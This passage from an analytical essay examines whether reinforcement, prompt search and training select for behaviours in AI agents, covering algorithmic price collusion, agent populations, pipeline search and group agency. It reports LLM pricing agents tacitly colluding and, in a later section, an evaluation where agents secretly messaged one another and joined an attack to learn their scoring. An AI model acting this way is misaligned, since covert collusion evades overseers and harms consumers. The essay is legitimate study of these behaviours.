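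This can happen with the payoffs from the partner-selection experiment, where two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while its partner earns 0. In this example, neither agent remembers past rounds or values future ones, and the learning rate is 0.15. Both are cooperating, with estimates of 3 points for cooperating and 2 for defecting. One tries defecting now and then, and after the fifth try its estimate for defecting reaches 3.11, so it begins to defect regularly. Its partner earns nothing for two more rounds and then defects too. Both now earn only 1 point a round, which lowers their estimates for defecting, and after two such rounds they switch back to cooperating at the same time.

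At that point, the first agent's estimates are 3 for cooperating and 2.70 for defecting. The estimate for cooperating comes from rounds in which its partner cooperated, but the estimate for defecting fell below 3 because its partner had started to defect. The partner's behavior confounds this comparison, as team size did in the example of the messaging teams. Cooperation has the higher estimate but does not cause higher rewards, so there is selection of cooperation but not selection for it.

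The simple policy-gradient update avoids this problem on average, because it compares actions chosen at random from the same starting point. A Q-table, by contrast, may compare an estimate from the last period with one that is thousands of periods old. Banchio and Mantegazza found that spontaneous coupling disappears if the algorithm explores carefully or accounts for what other actions would have earned.

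Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied a different market, where independent learners buy and sell a storable good, with batteries as the application. The learners saw only past market prices and their own payoffs, and they quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could be the cause, and that a regulator could prevent such outcomes by intervening while the agents learn. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) takes three conditions for spurious collusion from earlier work: agents explore little, update only the actions they choose, and often choose the same action at the same time.

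Calvano and colleagues' agents explored a great deal. In the main experiment, random choices alone updated each entry in an agent's table about 20 times on average. Agents without memory priced competitively, which also seems to count against insufficient exploration as the cause of high prices. But they may have done so either because they couldn't retaliate or because they learned about each price more thoroughly. Without memory, a table has 15 entries instead of 3,375, so each entry gets 225 times as many random trials unless the experimenter shortens the exploration phase.

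Another experiment by Calvano and colleagues shows that similar prices can have different causes. When the researchers started every entry at the same high value and turned off random exploration, the agents colluded almost perfectly. The researchers later classed high prices that result from such starting values as spurious and those in the main experiment as genuine, a difference that would be hard to see from the prices alone.

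More exploration doesn't necessarily lower prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. But *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes how agents can cooperate even when they never stop exploring. They keep switching strategies, but can spend much of their time cooperating if random choices rarely disrupt the cooperative strategies.

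### Does the price war deter price cuts?

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars follow price increases as well as price cuts. Some agents settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from them. Human cartels don't usually punish a member for charging more, so the price wars look less like enforcement.

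But a response can deter price cuts even if it also follows price increases. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in its simpler market used *win-stay, lose-shift*, a strategy that keeps an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperating if both players did the same thing last time and defecting otherwise. If one player defects once, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. The defector gets 4 points and then 1, instead of 3 each time, so it loses by defecting unless it heavily discounts the future. The same response would follow if one of two defectors cooperated. Epivent and Lambin's finding therefore doesn't rule out that high prices are selected for because they avoid retaliation.

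Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found punishment that doesn't depend on the rival's actions. The agents learned to punish themselves, which was enough to keep prices high.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) offer the most thorough criticism so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, stopped the learning and then tested the finished Q-tables. They reproduced the price war after a forced price cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also lowered its price after a forced price *increase*.

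In 914 pairs, prices eventually returned to the same level or cycle from every possible state. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the return to high prices cannot show whether agents are punishing a price cut, because it would follow any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices about 70% of the time. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as agents restarting cooperation. They also noticed that after a small cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them, which they thought a mechanical return would not explain. The return is weak evidence for either side. The cost of the price cut to the agent that made it is more informative, and the two studies agree on that.

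They disagree about larger plans. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible response to each agent's fixed table, which may involve a series of price changes. This response would have earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's actual strategy, or 10.4% more in five pairs trained until their behavior stabilized. They conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the deviations that would be more profitable. This is strong evidence that the agents' strategies are not the best responses to each other, at least over many periods.

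A long, carefully planned series of price cuts would have been a better strategy than keeping prices high, but agents hardly ever tried one, and none found this strategy. Late in training, an exploring agent usually tries one random price and then goes back to its preferred ones. This closely resembles the single cut that lost money in 92% of pairs. High prices may therefore still have been selected for over occasional cuts.

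Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired agents from different training runs. Average prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop in profit gain, from 85% to about 20%, although their agents were still learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The habits that keep prices high depend on the partner. This is compatible with selection for those habits, since a price that is profitable with one partner may not be with another.

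*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) partly supports Calvano and colleagues, using a faster algorithm that can set any price. The algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable. When punishments did not support the high prices, a profitable cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Such a small gain only weakly reinforces price cuts during training, so high prices might last in those simulations without effective deterrence.

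All these tests examine finished agents. To find out why the behaviors developed, an experimenter would have to change the training itself:

| Claim | Change to training | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| There was selection for high prices because they avoid retaliation | Show each agent last period's prices from an unrelated session | Prices fall to about the competitive level |
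| There was selection for retaliation because it deters price cuts | Train a new agent against a fixed partner that makes forced price cuts at a constant rate | The new agent doesn't learn to retaliate |
| Both result from how the program learns | In every period, update the estimates for all prices, including the rival's later reactions | High prices and retaliation both disappear |

Showing the agents unrelated prices prevents a price cut from triggering a reaction, whether from the rival or from the agent that made it. Unlike removing the agents' memory, it also keeps their tables the same size. If prices stay high anyway, retaliation isn't needed to explain them.

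The partner with the constant rate of forced cuts can still react to prices, but retaliation can't make it cut less often. A new agent that retaliates against it must gain in some other way, perhaps by keeping customers or bringing prices back up. Calvano and colleagues' agents began to raise their profits long before they finished learning, so it would also help to check copies of the tables saved during training. If prices rose before cuts became unprofitable, the threat of retaliation can't explain the initial rise.

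### Language models that never train on profit

Q-learning may matter little for pricing in practice. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use it, and *Artificial Collusion* argues that it learns collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. Language models do not need this long training period.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a language-model agent set prices for each seller in a market like Calvano's. They instructed each agent to maximize long-term profit but didn't mention cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In a later version of the paper, the researchers report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

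Two sets of instructions differed by only a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but prices were higher under the first set, with profits close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first set also wrote more in their reasoning about avoiding price wars.

Fish and colleagues tested whether this reasoning affected the prices. They reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices high, but it doesn't explain why the model writes such reasoning.

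The profits in these simulations can't explain why the model keeps prices high, because they never change the model's weights. The model may have learned from its training text that price wars are bad for business. In that case, training favored accurate prediction of the text, and high prices in a simulated market are a byproduct. Other parts of its training may also have contributed. Fish and colleagues say that what causes a model to avoid price wars in its training is still an open question. Researchers could test the role of the text, though at some expense, by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without texts about price wars, and comparing their prices.

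A single simulation may still contain a feedback loop. The agent can see past prices and its own sales, so early success with a high price may lead it to charge high prices later. To test this, an experimenter could show the agent sales and profit figures in which high prices do no better than low ones. If its prices rise just as much, the profits it earned earlier don't explain the rise.

Several studies from 2026 show that language-model agents respond to their circumstances. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that agents instructed to value the future charged more than short-sighted ones. Prices settled about 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% above it with three, and only 3% above it with five. A language-model agent facing a Q-learner stayed near competitive prices, but the experiment lasted only 1,000 periods, which is very short for a Q-learner.

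Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices under the instructions that stressed long-run profit. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making the agents' payoffs reflect the damages they might have to pay brought prices close to that level, and adding an active competitor lowered them further. The agents' tendency to keep prices high therefore responds to incentives, but this doesn't mean that profit produced it, since a model can respond sensibly to incentives that played no part in its training.

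Developers can also change a model's weights for reasons other than profit. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on explicit economic preferences and then testing it in a pricing game. If that training changes the model's prices, it does so without selecting for profit.

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two pricing agents the same prompt and had a language model revise it after each round of simulated markets, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The revised prompts advised the agents to keep stable relative discounts and avoid identical prices. The agents' total profit did not change significantly, but by the third round each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03) and prices were more stable.

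The records of prices and profits feed back into the prompt here, but it is less clear that profit selected anything. Each revision replaced the previous prompt whether or not it earned more. The advice could reflect assumptions about good pricing that the revising model already had. To test this, Tian could give that model records with the profits shuffled among the markets and see whether it still recommends stable discounts.

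Both sellers also receive the same prompt, so neither can gain an advantage from advice to undercut the other. A program that gave each seller its own prompt and kept whichever version raised that seller's profit could favor undercutting. Comparing it with a program that selects shared prompts by the sellers' total profit would show whether stable high prices depend on treating the pair as the unit of selection.

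## Groups and pipelines of language-model agents

Most groups of language-model agents, like the agents that set prices, run on a model whose weights stay fixed while the group works. The group's behavior can still change, because each agent reads new text at every step and may react differently.

A habit in such a group could come from the model's earlier training, from what an agent has read about its own results, or from copying between agents. What an agent has read matters only while it remains in the *context window*, the text that a model can take into account when it produces its next output. Each loop carries the habit forward in a different way, so an experimenter would have to interrupt each one differently:

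| Loop | What carries the habit forward | How to interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | The model's weights | Use a model trained on different data |
| Adaptation within the context window | The agent's record of its recent results | Erase the record, or replace it with another agent's |
| Copying between agents | Messages and visible actions | Hide the agents from one another |

### Trade in a survival game

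Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a small grid with food and tokens to gather. On each turn an agent could gather, move, trade, attack, rest or train. It also used up some food as upkeep each turn, and died if it ran out. The prompt described the agent's situation and its recent actions but gave no advice about strategy.

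Pasichnyk varied the upkeep cost and measured cooperation by counting completed trades. The last column below shows his counts divided by the length of each game.

| Upkeep | Trades | Attacks | Turns | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 76 | 60 | 0.18 |
| 2 (repeat) | 12 | 85 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 0.40 |

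He compares the totals to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that performance is best at a moderate level of stress. The rise at an upkeep of 5 fits this, but the low total at 7 is mostly a byproduct of early death. The agents in that game starved after only 20 turns, and until then they traded about twice as often per turn as agents with an upkeep of 2. Trades also made up 4% of actions at an upkeep of 7, compared with less than 2% at an upkeep of 2. Only the game at the lowest upkeep was repeated, so it is unclear how much of the peak at 5 is luck.

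Pasichnyk attributes the agents' behavior to the *pretrained policy*, the tendencies the model had before the game started, and compares these to genetic memory. This seems right about the origin of the tendency to trade. No game changed the weights, and the agents carried no strategies from one game to the next, so the benefits of trading on the grid can't explain why the model was ready to trade.

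Two feedback loops might explain some of the trading late in a game. If agents that trade live longer, a growing share of the surviving agents will be traders. This would be selection by filtering alone, as in Sober's toy, where no ball copies itself. An agent's record of recent actions could also lead it to repeat a trade that went well. To remove both loops, an experimenter could replace each dead agent with a fresh one and leave recent actions out of the prompt. If moderate scarcity still produced the most trade, the model would simply be responding to the situation described in its prompt.

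In another game, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce. Eight could propose mating, eight could accept, and upkeep was low. The agents never attacked each other, and they sent eight messages. He concludes that competition for mates eliminated aggression and produced communication that was absent under survival pressure. But agents in the survival games had no action for sending messages, so the lack of communication there can't be attributed to survival pressure. The reproduction game also had a smaller grid and fewer turns, and he ran it only once.

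Reproduction could not have selected for peaceful behavior in this game anyway. Only three offspring were born, and although they inherited attributes such as strength and charisma from their parents, with some mutation, the same model made every agent's decisions.

### Shared names and collective bias

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; journal version 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied conventions by having agents play a *naming game*. In each round, two agents each pick a name from a list and score points if the names match. Agents see the results of their own recent rounds but not the rest of the population, but populations still came to agree on one name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference for them, an effect the researchers call *collective bias*.

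It may seem odd that a group could have a bias that none of its members has. An invented example with two names, A and B, shows one way this could happen. Half the agents start with each name, so there is no initial preference. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B 40% of the time, and an agent that said B switches to A 30% of the time. If $x$ is the share of agents that use A and every agent plays once per round, the average change in a round is

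$$\Delta x=-0.1\,x(1-x).$$

The share falls from 50% to 47.5% after one round and to about 10% after 22 rounds. A test of each agent's first choice would show no bias, because the bias lies in how agents respond to disagreement.

In this example, there is selection for B in the copying loop, because agents' reluctance to give it up causes it to spread. Any matching pair scores the same, so B doesn't earn more points than A. The reluctance therefore most likely comes from the model's training, where it may be a byproduct of learning which words usually follow which.

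One objection to the whole experiment is that the model's training data may have included descriptions of naming games. The model could then recognize the setup and that players are supposed to converge. If so, earlier training explains why the agents try to agree, and it would be misleading to say the population invented the practice of having conventions. Agents that share weights may also pick the same name without influencing each other. If 90% of them would choose the same name when alone, about 81% of random pairs would match in the first round.

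Another of the study's findings is harder to reconcile with the objection. A committed minority that always used a different name could make the whole population abandon its convention. The agents were therefore responding to one another's current choices, not just recalling a memorized answer to the question "which name wins?" They could still have been following a memorized rule, such as "copy your partner". An experimenter could test for this by awarding points for *different* names and describing the game in unfamiliar terms. If the agents still converged, they would be following such a rule. If they stopped, they would be using the scores in their prompts, though training must still have given them the ability to do so.

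### How a search program proposes and keeps designs

A program that searches for a better pipeline can change the prompts, the order in which the agents work, or the code that connects them.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) describes a method called Meta Agent Search. A *meta agent*, a language model whose task is to design other agents, repeats these steps:

1. It reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores.
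2. It describes a new design in words and then writes it as code.
3. It reviews the design twice to make sure that the idea is new.
4. The program tests the design, and the meta agent can revise it up to five times if necessary.
5. The program adds the design and its score to the archive.

The archive keeps every design that completes these steps, including the bad ones, so a low score doesn't remove anything. Selection can only happen when the meta agent decides what to build on, or when the developer picks a design to use at the end. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) makes this explicit by writing the choice of what the meta agent sees as a separate step:

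$$\hat A=\phi(A),\qquad f_t\sim\Pi(\cdot\mid\hat A).$$

Here $A$ is the archive, $\phi$ is the rule that picks designs from it, and $\Pi$ is the meta agent, which reads those designs and then proposes the design $f_t$. If $\phi$ picks only high-scoring designs, the scores determine which designs have successors. If $\phi$ picks every design, the meta agent chooses which ones to imitate, and it may favor designs that resemble ones in its training data, regardless of their scores.

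In the same paper, showing the meta agent all the earlier designs worked worse than showing it none, while an evolutionary rule for picking parents did better. When a search does just as well without its archive, the good ideas in its designs probably came from the model's training, and the search mainly tested them and identified the best.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that can edit their own code. A program picks parents from an archive of agents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The program tests the new agent on coding problems, keeps it if it still works and can still edit code, and discards it otherwise. Better-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but weaker ones can also be chosen, because a mediocre agent may lead to a much better one several steps later. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are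 fixed, so an agent can't improve its chances by rewriting them.

Several newer methods change what the search selects. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's *clade*, meaning all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the problems and its three descendants solve 38%, 41% and 39%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants solve 45%, 50% and 46%. A search that ranks potential parents by their own scores would choose A over B, but one that ranks them by their descendants' scores would choose B. Ranking by descendants could favor tidy code that is easy to modify, even if tidiness never helped an agent solve a problem.

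*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents among recent work, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Explaining an agent's habits then requires identifying which version of the procedure produced them.

*GEPA* (2025) presents a method for evolving prompts. A language model reads records of what happened when the agents used a prompt, writes down what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt. Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It can learn from fewer runs partly because it uses the full records, while a policy-gradient update uses only a number for each run. A model that reads the record may notice, for example, that the tester agent never received the file, though it may also attribute the failure to the wrong instruction.

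GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto, and "Pareto" refers to how it picks prompts to revise. It keeps a prompt as a candidate if that prompt has the best score, or ties for it, on at least one example. Suppose prompt A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three examples, prompt B scores 60 on all of them, and prompt C scores 55 on all of them. A has the highest average, but B is best on two of the examples, so GEPA keeps both and drops C. This preserves more variety than keeping only A, which gives the developer more chances to see a prompt with one instruction but not another.

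### Ten pipelines, a checker and a sign-off

Search that copies whole prompts or programs is especially prone to hitchhiking because each contains many parts. Suppose a developer has ten pipelines. Two of them contain a useful checker, an agent that looks for errors in the final answer. One of those two also ends every answer with a polite sign-off that has no effect on the score. The search program selects the two pipelines with a checker and replaces the original ten with five copies of each. The share of pipelines with a checker rises from 20% to 100%, and the share with the sign-off rises from 10% to 50%.

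There is selection of the sign-off but no selection for it. Suppose pipelines with a checker score 80 and the others score 50. At the start, the pipeline with the sign-off scores 80, while the other nine average about 53. After the copying, all ten score 80, so the sign-off no longer goes with a higher score.

The sign-off occurred together with a checker by luck. If it had started in a randomly chosen one of the ten pipelines, it would have had a 20% chance of spreading to half the copies and an 80% chance of disappearing, so its average share would have stayed at 10%. But pipelines have many incidental features. If 20 useless features each start in one randomly chosen pipeline, about four of them will spread to half the population. A winning design is therefore likely to contain some useless parts, and their presence is no evidence that they helped it win.

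A meta agent that reads the ten original scores may add sign-offs to its next designs because the pipeline with the sign-off did well. The sign-off's apparent connection with the score then causes it to spread further than it would have by hitchhiking alone, even though it still has no effect on the score. Sharing experience between agents, as in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), could instead reduce hitchhiking, because an agent that learns about the checker from another lineage can adopt it without the sign-off.

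The usual way to find out which part matters is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one component and measure the result. Published ablations often concern the search itself. *Darwin Godel Machine*, for example, reports that its search did worse when either self-modification or the archive was removed. *GEPA* reports worse results when the program always revised the prompt with the best average score. These findings help explain what makes a search work, but they don't show which instructions in the winning prompt, or which lines in the winning agent's code, raised its score. To find that out, a developer would have to remove parts of the finished design one at a time.

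Even then, she would learn only what the parts do now. The archive can help with their history because it often contains a design's ancestors. If the checker raised the score by 30 points in the first pipeline that had one, and the program chose that pipeline as a parent because of its score, there was selection for the checker. If the checker made no difference until someone added a second agent several generations later, it was at first copied along with the rest of the pipeline, without being selected for.

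### Training language models as a team

Developers can also train the agents' weights together. Many early attempts went badly. *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports an explanation from Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI: earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. If the training rewards teams for reaching their objectives and messages help them do so, it selects for useful messaging. Brown's account makes this plausible but doesn't specify which habits the reward strengthened.

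Teams of language models also have a version of the lazy-agent problem from earlier reinforcement learning. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studies pairs in which one agent plans and monitors while the other does the detailed reasoning. Often one agent came to dominate and the other contributed very little, so the pair was in effect a single agent.

The clumsy-teammate explanation for lazy agents in simple games may apply here too, but the 2025 paper offers a different one. The training objective divides each run's update by its number of turns. If $T$ is that number, each action gets a push in proportion to

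$$\frac{R-b}{T},$$

where $R$ is the run's reward and $b$ is the baseline. An action in a successful run of two turns therefore gets a larger push than an action in an equally successful run of five. An agent can shorten a run by handing over an empty plan and leaving its partner to finish.

A failed short run also pushes its actions down harder, so the bias depends on the situation. Suppose the team succeeds on half its attempts at a question, so the baseline is 0.5. In one attempt the opening exchange has gone well, and the team will succeed 80% of the time whatever the planner does. If the planner hands over an empty plan, the run ends after two turns and the average push is $0.3/2=0.15$. If it discusses the problem properly, the run lasts five turns and the average push is $0.3/5=0.06$. The update favors the empty plan although both choices succeed equally often. If the opening has gone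 badly and the team will succeed only 20% of the time, the average pushes are $-0.15$ and $-0.06$, and the update favors discussion.

Earlier we found that, on average, training doesn't make an action more or less likely if the action has no effect on reward. That result assumed the same weighting for every action, but here the weighting depends on how long the action makes the run. Empty plans don't do better than real ones by the measure the developer cares about. They spread in the promising situation because they shorten the run, and the update depends on length as well as reward. We can reasonably call this selection for short runs, provided we count success by what the loop strengthens. If we counted success by reward alone, we couldn't explain why empty plans spread.

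A developer could check this explanation by weighting all runs equally and training again. If the lazy agents become active, the division by $T$ caused their inactivity. If they don't, the partner may be good enough to manage alone. The 2025 paper's remedy includes measuring how much each turn influences what comes later, which at least distinguishes an agent that says little and has little effect from one whose few words change the outcome.

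### How much of a team's success comes from collaboration

A team may also succeed because it uses more computing power than a single agent. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, complain that research on multi-agent systems proceeds by trial and error and seldom separates the two. They propose a measure called *collaboration gain*:

$$\Gamma=\frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}.$$

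$\Phi_M$ is the team's performance, and $\Phi_S$ is the best that a single agent can do with the same total budget. If the ratio $\Phi_M/\Phi_S$ is above 1, the team does better than its resources alone would explain. If it is 1 or below, any advantage over an ordinary single agent comes from the extra resources.

The token budget makes a large difference. Suppose a single agent scores 40, a team of eight scores 50, and a single agent that can write as many tokens as the whole team scores 48. The team scores 25% higher than the first agent, but $\Gamma$ is only about 1.04 because the extra tokens alone would account for 8 of the team's 10 extra points.

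Fan and colleagues leave the budget to be defined for each task, so it may count tokens, tool calls or something else. Whether it counts computing or time matters a lot for large teams. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic found that 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but that the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much agents get in each other's way, using a formula from economics in which $n$ workers make progress $n^\lambda$ times as fast as one. He estimates that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. At 0.6, a hundred agents work about 16 times as fast as one. That is a large gain when time is limited, but if the limit is on total tokens, a single agent working a hundred times as long would get much further than the team.

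Some evidence suggests that teams can also do things a single agent can't. The newsletter describes a September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley in which teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. Only the team ever finished one of the tasks. But Brown gives the team approach less than 10% of the credit for the 10,000-agent effort behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, and gives most of it to the underlying model. He says OpenAI hasn't tried the problem with fewer agents because such runs are so expensive, which means his figure is an informed guess rather than the result of an ablation.

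Fan and colleagues suggest two steps for finding out which features of a team matter. Researchers first change one feature and see whether performance improves. They then count a feature that improves performance as a genuine cause of collaboration gain if and only if $\Gamma$ is above 1.

This rule can credit the wrong feature. Suppose a team scores 60 and a single agent with the same budget scores 50, so $\Gamma$ is 1.2. The developer then gives every agent a calculator, including the single agent. The team now scores 66 and the single agent scores 55. Performance has improved and $\Gamma$ is still 1.2, so the calculator passes both steps, even though it raises both scores by the same 10%. It would be better to compare $\Gamma$ with and without the feature. Here $\Gamma$ doesn't change, so the calculator would correctly get no credit for the team's advantage over a single agent.

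Collaboration gain describes what a team can do now, but a feedback loop may respond to something else. Most search programs rank designs by their score, and if they ignore how much computing each design uses, they will favor designs that use more. A pipeline in which five agents debate may win because it produces five answers and takes a vote. The search has then selected for producing several answers, and the debate is a byproduct. A developer could test this by letting the same five agents vote without reading each other's arguments. If the score stays the same, she can remove the debate and use fewer tokens.

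### Coordination that nobody planned

Developers sometimes find their agents collaborating when they were supposed to work alone. In the most prominent case, an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026, agents used a shared software registry to exchange messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how this habit arose. Agents work separately in most of OpenAI's training, but in some of it they have tools to delegate tasks and communicate. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents without these tools communicated anyway. Often one agent had left itself a note in an external system, and others found it and realized they could reply.

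OpenAI believes that unauthorized communication started as *generalization* from multi-agent training, in which the agents applied what they had learned in permitted teamwork to situations where it was not allowed. This would mean it began as a byproduct. But OpenAI also found that its more severe forms became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident. Training may have favored these forms at that stage because shared answers raised the agents' rewards, which would make them a co-opted byproduct. The agents may also have become more persistent in general, or better at finding places to leave notes, and communicated more as a result. We would expect the increase in each case.

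Two changes to the training would help separate these explanations. If OpenAI removed the multi-agent tasks and unauthorized communication never appeared, that would support its account of the origin. If it kept those tasks but prevented agents from reading each other's notes, and agents still left more and more notes, then the benefit of sharing information wouldn't explain the increase. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a similar proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR wants outside researchers to be able to search training data for earlier instances of a behavior, trace it to the training runs that reinforced it, and ideally remove parts of the data to see what changes.

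METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents' conduct during the evaluation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Most of the agents that joined the attack hoped to learn how the evaluation would score them. Many also wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They often recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. The investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts and warn that these made mistakes, but the general picture is well supported because the agents' actions frequently matched their stated reasons. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. An agent could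 have learned to help its peers from human writing, from permitted teamwork, or from training runs in which unauthorized messages raised its reward, and it might give the same reasons in all three cases. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had received some training in collaboration, which makes permitted teamwork a likely source but leaves open whether training also favored unauthorized collaboration.

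## From selected behavior to group goals

When hundreds of agents help one another with an attack, as OpenAI's did, they can look like a single agent with a goal of its own. Someone could argue for that conclusion in three steps:

1. Training selected for a collective behavior because it produced a certain effect.
2. Producing that effect is therefore the behavior's function.
3. The group therefore has that effect as a goal.

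Even the first step is unproven for OpenAI's agents, so an invented case is easier to work with. In a team of coding agents, any agent that finds a failed test posts a warning on the message board, and its teammates stop building on the broken code. Suppose reruns have shown that the warnings spread in training because they kept agents off broken code, which raised the reward. Does the team have the goal of keeping its agents off broken code?

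### Why a function is not yet a goal

Garson's theory defines a function as an effect that caused a trait to spread or last, so on that theory the second step follows almost directly from the first. A philosopher who thinks functions require reproduction would accept the second step only if the program copied agents or teams.

The third step requires more than a function, since the heart's function is to pump blood but nobody thinks the heart has a goal. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a sunflower, which reliably turns to follow the sun but is not an agent. He accepts that agents typically achieve their goals because of selection or design, but he says they must also adapt their behavior to keep pursuing a goal when circumstances change. For example, a robot that sets fallen bottles upright has to detect each bottle's size, shape and position and adjust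 its movements.

The coding team's message board could go offline. If posting is a fixed response, the agents keep trying to post, and their teammates build on broken code. If the team pursues the goal, the agents put their warnings in the shared files or lock the broken ones. If the board never failed in training, the two kinds of team could have identical records of success from it.

*Optimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes two ways of becoming good at something. In *selective* optimization, a process such as evolution favors behavior that achieves an outcome, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. In *predictive* optimization, behavior is guided by predictions about how to achieve the outcome, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. Behavior that comes only from selection tends to work poorly in new conditions. For instance, humans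 inherited drives that once led to more offspring, but many people now use contraceptives.

Selection can also produce predictors, and the post treats all predictive optimizers as products of selection. One commenter suggests that this happens when conditions vary so much that selecting an agent that can work out a response is easier than selecting the responses themselves. If the coding team's board had often failed in many different ways during training, training would have been more likely to produce a flexible team.

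Even if every agent in a group is predictive, the group may not be. For example, each coding agent may plan its own work carefully while no agent or procedure in the team tracks whether the warnings get through.

### List and Pettit's conditions

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports three conditions for agency that Pettit and the philosopher Christian List set out in a 2011 book and consider necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent must have representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and a capacity to act on both.

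A coding team could meet these conditions through its organization. A shared list of which files pass their tests would represent how things are. A rule that agents use only working files could serve as the motivation, and a procedure that reassigns work whenever the list changes would provide the capacity to act. For the list and the rule to count, the agents would have to read the list and follow the rule.

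Acting together is not enough for a group to have goals of its own. Pettit imagines people on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a child. The way they are organized does not determine what they would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans, and these keep working when its staff change. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only one evaluation, so it could not establish how the same group would have acted in a very different one.

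Pettit also thinks that people can form a group agent only if they knowingly go along with their parts in it. He accepts ant colonies as agents without requiring this of the ants. It is unclear whether language-model agents are more like the people or the ants in this respect.

Some philosophers reject group agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes Lewis's argument, made shortly after the Second World War, that only individuals act and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List replies that economists and political scientists can't explain the behavior of firms and states without treating them as agents, which he takes as a provisional reason to believe that they are agents. He doesn't extend this argument to every group that cooperates. When workers strike,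 for example, he regards the individual workers as the agents.

### The view that a predictable pattern is enough

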